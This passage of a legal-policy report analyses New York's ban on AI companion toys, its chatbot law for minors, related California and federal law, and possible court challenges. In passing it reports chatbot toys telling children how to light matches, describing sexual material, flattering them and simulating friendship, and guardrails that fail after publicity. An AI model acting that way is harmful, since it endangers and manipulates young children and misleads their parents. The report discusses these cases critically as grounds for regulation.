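The October law forbids chatbots to promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating and drug or alcohol abuse, but surprisingly, it has no general rule against dangerous advice. The state could argue that telling a distressed child where to find knives facilitates self-harm. That argument would be much weaker if a curious six-year-old asked the GoLabs panda about matches. The attorney general can extend the law to other features by regulation, but only if they simulate companionship or a relationship or tend to deceive minors,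 and accurate instructions for lighting a match do neither.

The law may also forbid harmless pretending. Its unsafe features include any reply suggesting that the chatbot is a "real or fictional individual or character" that is human, is alive or has human emotions. A toy parrot that says it is a pirate and loves treasure seems to break this rule, even if it never asks the child anything about herself. A toy rabbit that says it is "happy" to open an imaginary present might break it too.

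Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, raised the related question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Flattery is one of the forbidden features, and nearly every toy for small children praises them. It would be hard to write instructions that let a toy say "That's correct" but not "You're so clever!"

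The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to make a company give up its profits and destroy data it obtained unlawfully, along with algorithms trained on that data. The New York State Senate's text of the law doesn't define a violation. If every forbidden sentence counted as one, a single afternoon of conversation with a toy could lead to very large penalties.

### What the toy ban adds, and what outlasts it

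Without the toy ban, companies could still sell talking teddy bears in New York after 1 January, but under the October law the toys could no longer act as a child's friend. That law would remove most of the features that make a toy an AI companion. It would also cover many toys that the ban does not.

The ban adds a rule that is much easier to enforce than the October law. To prove a violation of that law, the state has to show that a toy said something forbidden, which is difficult because a chatbot says something different each time. Under the ban, the state can prove a violation without such evidence, even before any child has talked to the toy.

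The October law protects children whose toys the ban doesn't cover, because it applies to conversations regardless of when the toy was sold. From January 1, the operator of a robot that a Buffalo family bought in 2025 may have to change how it talks, which could make it less friendly, or switch its chatbot off.

When the toy ban ends in February 2032, both chatbot laws will remain unless legislators change them. Companies could then sell companion toys again, but only without the twelve features. The ban's expiry may therefore matter less than it seems, as long as courts don't strike down the October law and the attorney general enforces it.

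California's rules will be looser in 2031. Its 2025 chatbot law will still require a crisis protocol. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also tell the user that they are talking to AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. It must take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing *visual* sexual material or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct". A toy rabbit that described bondage aloud, without suggesting that the child try it, might not break either rule. A newer law could help. Levy reported that in September Newsom signed a bill that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to independent audits.

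### What federal law covers

In 2008 Congress made an industry safety standard, ASTM F963, mandatory for toys. It covers physical hazards such as small parts, sharp edges, magnets, batteries and loud noise. An independent laboratory has to test toys for children aged 12 or younger, and the maker or importer has to certify that they comply. The standard has no test for what a toy says, so a toy bear that explains how to light a match can pass.

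The Consumer Product Safety Commission can also order recalls of products with defects that create a substantial risk of injury. It might argue that a chatbot that teaches small children to use matches has such a defect. This would be a new use of the power, and the commission would have to decide how many bad answers make a toy defective.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) governs how companies handle what a child says to a toy. It applies to online services for children under 13, including internet-connected toys. Before collecting a child's information, a company generally has to tell parents what it collects and get their verifiable consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law, with penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and state attorneys general can also sue.

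The FTC updated the COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Several of them bear directly on chatbot toys:

- Companies need separate parental consent to share a child's data with third parties, unless the sharing is integral to the service.
- They can't keep the data indefinitely, and need a written policy on when they delete it.
- They need a written security program.
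- Voiceprints now count as personal information.

Sending a child's question to a model company so that the toy can answer is presumably integral to the service. According to the FTC's explanation of the rule, letting that company train its AI on the question is not integral, so a parent should be able to allow the toy to send questions but refuse to let the company train on them.

The rule's exception for voice recordings that a company deletes immediately doesn't cover a toy that also collects the child's name. A company will normally need parental consent if its toy stores information about a child.

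Following the new rule properly should make exposures like Bondu's less likely, but COPPA doesn't regulate what a toy says. A company could get parents' consent, encrypt the data it collects and delete it after a month, and still sell a toy that talks about sex.

The FTC's broader power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices can indirectly cover what a toy says. For example, the agency could act against a company that advertises "child-safe conversations" while knowing that its guardrails fail. States have similar laws, and in October eight of them sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. If they win, attorneys general elsewhere will have a model for suing over a toy's conversations without needing a law specific to toys.

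### Congress and the other states

Pluribus News reported that by early June 2026 a member of Congress had introduced a bill on AI toys, and a Maryland bill to regulate them had died. In late October Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. The federal bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Maryland's bill would have set a different precedent by regulating the toys instead of banning them as New York and California did. Its sponsors can try again when the legislature meets in January, though colleagues may now ask why Maryland should adopt weaker rules than the two larger states.

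States have been more willing to pass laws on companion chatbots in general. In June, The Toy Association told its members that a growing number had done so that year. Such laws can cover chatbot toys even if toymakers never came up in the debate. Gluck expects that other states could copy either New York's list of forbidden features or California's audits when their legislatures return in 2027.

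### Germany's ban on the Cayla doll

Germany used an existing law to take the talking doll My Friend Cayla off the market in February 2017. The doll listened through a microphone and answered questions using a phone app and the internet. Its Bluetooth connection wasn't properly protected, so a stranger nearby could connect and listen or speak to a child. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, classified Cayla as a concealed surveillance device under the law, which prohibited making, selling or owning transmitters disguised as everyday objects.

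The ban was harsher than New York's in that it made the doll illegal to own, while New York lets families keep their toys. The agency told parents to destroy the doll but said it didn't plan to take action against them.

Cayla is a more useful precedent on privacy than on companionship. The agency objected to how the doll could listen, and might have been satisfied with a more secure connection and a visible sign that the microphone was on. The same reasoning could apply to a toy that listens whenever it is switched on, as PIRG found that Curio's rocket does, if families can't tell that it is transmitting. It wouldn't apply to a well-secured toy bear that tells a four-year-old it will miss her.

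The European Union's new toy safety regulation comes closer to that problem. The EU adopted it in 2025, and it applies from August 2030. It extends toy safety to include children's mental health, and manufacturers of digital toys will have to assess the risks to it before selling the toys. When the regulation takes effect, about a year and a half before New York's ban runs out, European regulators will have to work out how to test for those risks.

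## Legal challenges the ban could face

As of early December 2026, no one appeared to have filed or announced a lawsuit over New York's ban or California's. Two days after Hochul signed the law, The Dispute Index listed as unknown whether a toy company or industry group would challenge it. *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) still described California's pause as upcoming. A company that wants a court to block a ban before it takes effect has until 1 January in California and 22 February in New York.

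Critics have mostly objected to the bans' policy and wording. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) records two opponents of California's bill. Retailers wanted shops to be liable only for knowing violations, and the Civil Justice Association of California called the definition of a toy unclear. Neither argued that the ban restricted free speech, conflicted with federal law or burdened interstate trade. Those are the obvious arguments for a legal challenge, but they come from general law, and nobody seems to have made them publicly against a toy ban.

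Two of the possible challenges came up over Senator Padilla's earlier bill on companion chatbots, whose definition California's toy ban now uses. In July 2025, he told a committee that he was willing to keep working on "the First Amendment concerns", according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI online safety bills amid free speech concerns*. The article also reported worries that federal law might override the bill.

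### Whether a talking bear is speech

A chatbot toy is a manufactured object whose main function is to talk, so a court would first have to decide whether banning it is more like banning a toy with a sharp edge or banning a book for its ideas. A state needs only a rational reason to ban the sharp-edged toy, but it almost always loses when it bans a book for its ideas, because the First Amendment protects speech.

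The toy makers' best precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court voted 7–2 to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The majority treated games as speech because, like books and films, they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. The justices in the majority did not think the player's participation in the story changed this. A toy maker could argue that a toy bear that tells stories and talks about dinosaurs is at least as expressive as a violent video game.

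Chatbot toys differ from the games because people wrote the games' dialogue. The maker of a chatbot bear writes its personality and standing instructions, but nobody at the company chooses or reads the bear's sentences before the child hears them.

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit that Sewell Setzer's mother brought against the company behind the chatbot he used. Conway wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", and that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed.

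The decision helps New York only a little, because it came from one trial judge at an early stage of the case and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. No appeals court reviewed it, since Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Setzer's mother and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The lawsuit that eight states filed against OpenAI in October could raise the question again.

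Conway also let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. A toy maker might use the same argument to avoid the question of who is speaking, because a listener's right doesn't obviously depend on a human having written each sentence. *Brown* confirmed that children have First Amendment rights too, though the argument sounds much more strained for a three-year-old with a plush rabbit than for a twelve-year-old who discusses history with a robot.

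### How strictly a court would review the ban

Even if a toy's conversation counts as speech, a court could uphold the ban. Much depends on whether the court thinks New York is restricting the toys because of what they talk about.

| How the court sees the ban | What New York must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on a product | A rational reason | The ban stands |
| A limit on speech, but not because of its content | An important interest, and a rule that doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary | Could go either way |
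| A limit on speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it | The ban probably falls |

A toy maker challenging the ban could use the definition of an AI companion to support its case. Two of the three required features, unprompted emotional questions and dialogue about personal matters, concern the subject of the conversation, so the definition appears to regulate content.

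New York could reply that the three features together describe a function, simulating a relationship, and that the ban favors no idea over another. A companion toy is illegal whether it is cheerful, gloomy or devout, and a child can still hear the same things from a book or another toy. The state could also cite the Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025. The justices upheld a law that would have shut the app down in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. They applied the middle test because Congress was concerned about data collection rather than the videos' content.

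I think the state has the stronger argument here when a company sells the toy as a best friend, though a judge could reasonably disagree.

### What *Brown* would demand as evidence

If the strictest test applied, New York would have trouble with its evidence. In *Brown*, California relied on studies that linked violent games to aggression in children. The Court objected that the studies showed correlation rather than causation, and that the effects were small and no different from those of cartoons. It said that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" under this test because the state bears the risk of uncertainty.

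New York's best evidence concerns chatbots' sexual and dangerous answers, but the ban depends instead on simulated relationships, and the research on those is limited.

A challenger would also point to milder measures. Hinduja (2026) opposed California's bill in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, arguing that scrutiny makes toys safer than bans do. He cited the audit that Kumma's maker ran after PIRG exposed the bear. His argument was about policy, but a challenger could easily use it in a legal brief. New York could answer that the Alilo bunny failed again after the same kind of publicity.

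Legislators have drafted alternatives to a ban. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a California bill that would have stopped chatbots, by default, from keeping a child's conversations for more than 48 hours, and limited the time a child could spend with them. It also reproduces Newsom's 2025 veto of a stricter chatbot bill, which he feared might "unintentionally lead to a total ban on the use of these products by minors". Eleven months later he signed a total ban on selling chatbot toys. The two decisions are compatible, because a teenager has more use for a general chatbot than a toddler has for a chatbot toy, but a challenger would certainly quote the veto.

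New York's ban is harder to defend as a way to help parents than the law in *Brown*, because that law let parents buy the games for their children, while the ban leaves them no way to buy a companion toy in the state.

### Recent rulings on children and the internet

Appeals courts have recently been more receptive to child-protection laws than *Brown* might suggest. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reviewed California's design rules for online services that children use. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the court rejected the argument that the whole law unlawfully restricted content, but parts of it remain blocked, some because they are too vague. New York's ban could also be challenged as vague, because there are open questions about what counts as an AI companion.

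In June the Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick complained that the majority relied on "cherry-picked" horror stories and ignored contrary evidence (Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*). If he is right, the ruling is encouraging for New York, whose case also includes alarming examples and few long-term studies.

NetChoice, the technology trade group that challenged the Ohio law, plans to ask the Supreme Court to review it. The law "restricts access to massive quantities of constitutionally protected speech", the group said in a filing quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026). If the justices take the case, their decision could matter more to the toy ban than any court ruling on chatbots so far. But Ohio's law concerns parental consent for access to posts that people wrote, so a victory for either side wouldn't settle whether a state can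 ban chatbot toys.

### Federal product safety law

Preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, looks like a weaker argument. The main provision is 15 U.S.C. 2075, part of the law that governs the Consumer Product Safety Commission. It bars a state from setting its own requirements for a product's performance, contents or design if a federal safety standard already deals with the same risk of injury, unless the state's requirements are identical to the federal ones.

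A ban on toys with certain software is arguably a requirement about their contents or design. But the federal toy standard has no test for conversation, so it doesn't seem to address the same risk as the ban. The standard limits how easily a toy can catch fire. That risk differs from a toy panda teaching a child to strike a match, though a toy maker might argue that the standard already covers burns. Emotional dependency is even less like the risks the standard covers, and may not count as a "risk of injury", which federal law defines as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness.

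Courts have also read similar provisions narrowly. In 1992, federal rules restricted small parts in toys for children under three, and Connecticut required choking warnings on toys for somewhat older children. The toy industry sued, but the federal appeals court that covers New York let Connecticut keep its law.

A change to the federal toy standard could strengthen the argument that federal law preempts the ban before it ends in 2032. The standard comes from ASTM, a private standards body whose committees include manufacturers, and ASTM's revisions normally become binding unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission objects within 90 days. A new section on dangerous advice from chatbots could give toy makers a serious preemption argument, at least for that risk. New York could then ask the commission for an exemption, which is available for stricter state rules that don't unduly burden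 interstate commerce. The Toy Association's voluntary guidelines wouldn't support a preemption argument unless they became part of a federal standard.

The federal children's privacy law also overrides inconsistent state rules, but a challenge on that basis seems unlikely to succeed. A toy maker could argue that the federal law allows a toy to keep information about a child if her parents consent, while New York bans the toy partly because it keeps that information. However, being allowed to collect data doesn't give the maker a right to sell the product that collects it.

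### Washington's attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could remove the ban directly by passing a law that overrides state AI rules. In 2025 it considered a temporary bar on some state AI regulation, but negotiators removed the provision from the budget bill before President Trump signed the bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that directs the US attorney general to challenge state laws that hold back AI development. The order can't cancel a state law by itself. According to *New Laws in New York Apply Guardrails to AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), the administration would have to sue state by state, presumably on constitutional grounds.

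The order also directs officials to propose a federal law that would override state AI laws while exempting child-safety protections. That exemption applies to the proposed legislation and doesn't expressly stop the attorney general from suing over a child-safety law, though challenging a ban on chatbot toys would seem inconsistent with the administration's stated goal of protecting children.

The White House followed with a framework for Congress in March 2026. According to The Toy Association's summary, the White House called for stronger protections for minors and for avoiding a patchwork of state laws, while preserving states' ability to address local concerns. Supporters and opponents of a toy ban could both cite the framework.

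Members of Congress have since proposed several versions of an override:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A ban on selling toys probably doesn't target the development of models, so New York's ban should survive it.
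- That same month the White House offered to support federal online safety laws, including the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification, if Congress blocked state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported. Under such a deal, children could gain federal protection online and lose a state ban on toys.
- A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Its effect on toys would depend on how it defined an AI law and what it exempted.

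None of these proposals had overridden New York's ban by early December, and they too will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January. Members of Congress would find the toy ban harder to vote against than most state AI laws, so any final deal seems likely to include an exemption for child safety.

### Selling across state lines

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not favor their own businesses over outsiders. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures. California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The Court still upheld the law because California applied the same rule to its own farmers and was regulating what shops sold within its borders.

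New York's ban fits this pattern well. It treats local companies no better than outsiders, and its ban on manufacturing puts local companies at a disadvantage. A toy maker could complain that it would have to redesign its product for the whole country, but the pork producers made much the same complaint and lost, and removing a toy's memory for customers in one state is presumably easier than rebuilding a pig farm.

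Courts can still strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state sellers alike if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how courts should weigh the two, though a majority rejected the producers' claim. A challenger to the toy ban would have to show a heavy burden on trade, which would be difficult because the market is small and Amazon and eBay have already mostly left it.

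*Ross* also helps New York answer the online seller in Texas. The Court left in place an older limit on state laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. New York therefore couldn't punish a Dallas shop for selling a robot over the counter to a tourist from Queens. But if the shop mails the robot to Queens, the sale has an obvious connection to New York.

A New York court would also need authority over the seller, which it usually has when the seller ships goods to customers in the state. In 2010 a federal appeals court let the fashion house Chloé sue a California handbag seller in New York, because he had shipped a counterfeit bag to the Bronx and his company had sold dozens of other items to New Yorkers. A vendor in China that mails a few $29 toy rabbits to New York is in a similar legal position, though it is harder to penalize.

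### Who would have reason to sue

A company such as Miko or Curio has the most direct reason to sue, because the ban could reduce its sales. But it could also change its toy or ask a court to declare that the toy isn't an AI companion, which would let it keep selling without overturning the law. Both options are cheaper than a constitutional case. A lawsuit could also force the company to hand over internal test results and records of children's conversations, which few toy brands would want made public.

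NetChoice has more experience with such cases and is more willing to bring them. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) reports that the group sued the state on 13 November over a law that requires warnings on social media. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that it has also challenged the state's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts personalized feeds for minors, on First Amendment grounds. But a trade group normally needs a member that the law harms in order to sue. Amazon and eBay have been members, but they have voluntarily removed most of these toys and have little to gain from defending them in court.

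AI model companies might care more about the precedent than about the toys. A ruling that chatbot output isn't speech could weaken their position in later cases, so they have some reason to avoid a dispute over toys for small children. New York's October law on chatbots and minors would be a more natural target because it directly restricts what chatbots may say. A decision on that law could settle much of the free speech question for the toy ban.

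The two states also differ in whom a challenger could sue. In New York, a challenger would sue the attorney general, who enforces the ban. California's ban relies on lawsuits by injured people. In 2021 the Supreme Court made it difficult to challenge a privately enforced law before it is enforced, because there may be no official for a court to restrain. The California Department of Justice may have made a challenge easier by telling legislators that it expects to prosecute violations.

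A toy company may therefore first raise the constitutional arguments as a defense, after New York's attorney general sues it. A company facing penalties of $15,000 a day has a much stronger reason to pay for a First Amendment case than one that has lost a few hundred sales. If the company won, the lack of a severability clause could make it slightly easier to strike down the rest of the law. But a case that began in 2028 and went through two appeals could easily still be pending when the ban expires in February 2032, and the courts might then dismiss it without deciding whether the ban was lawful.
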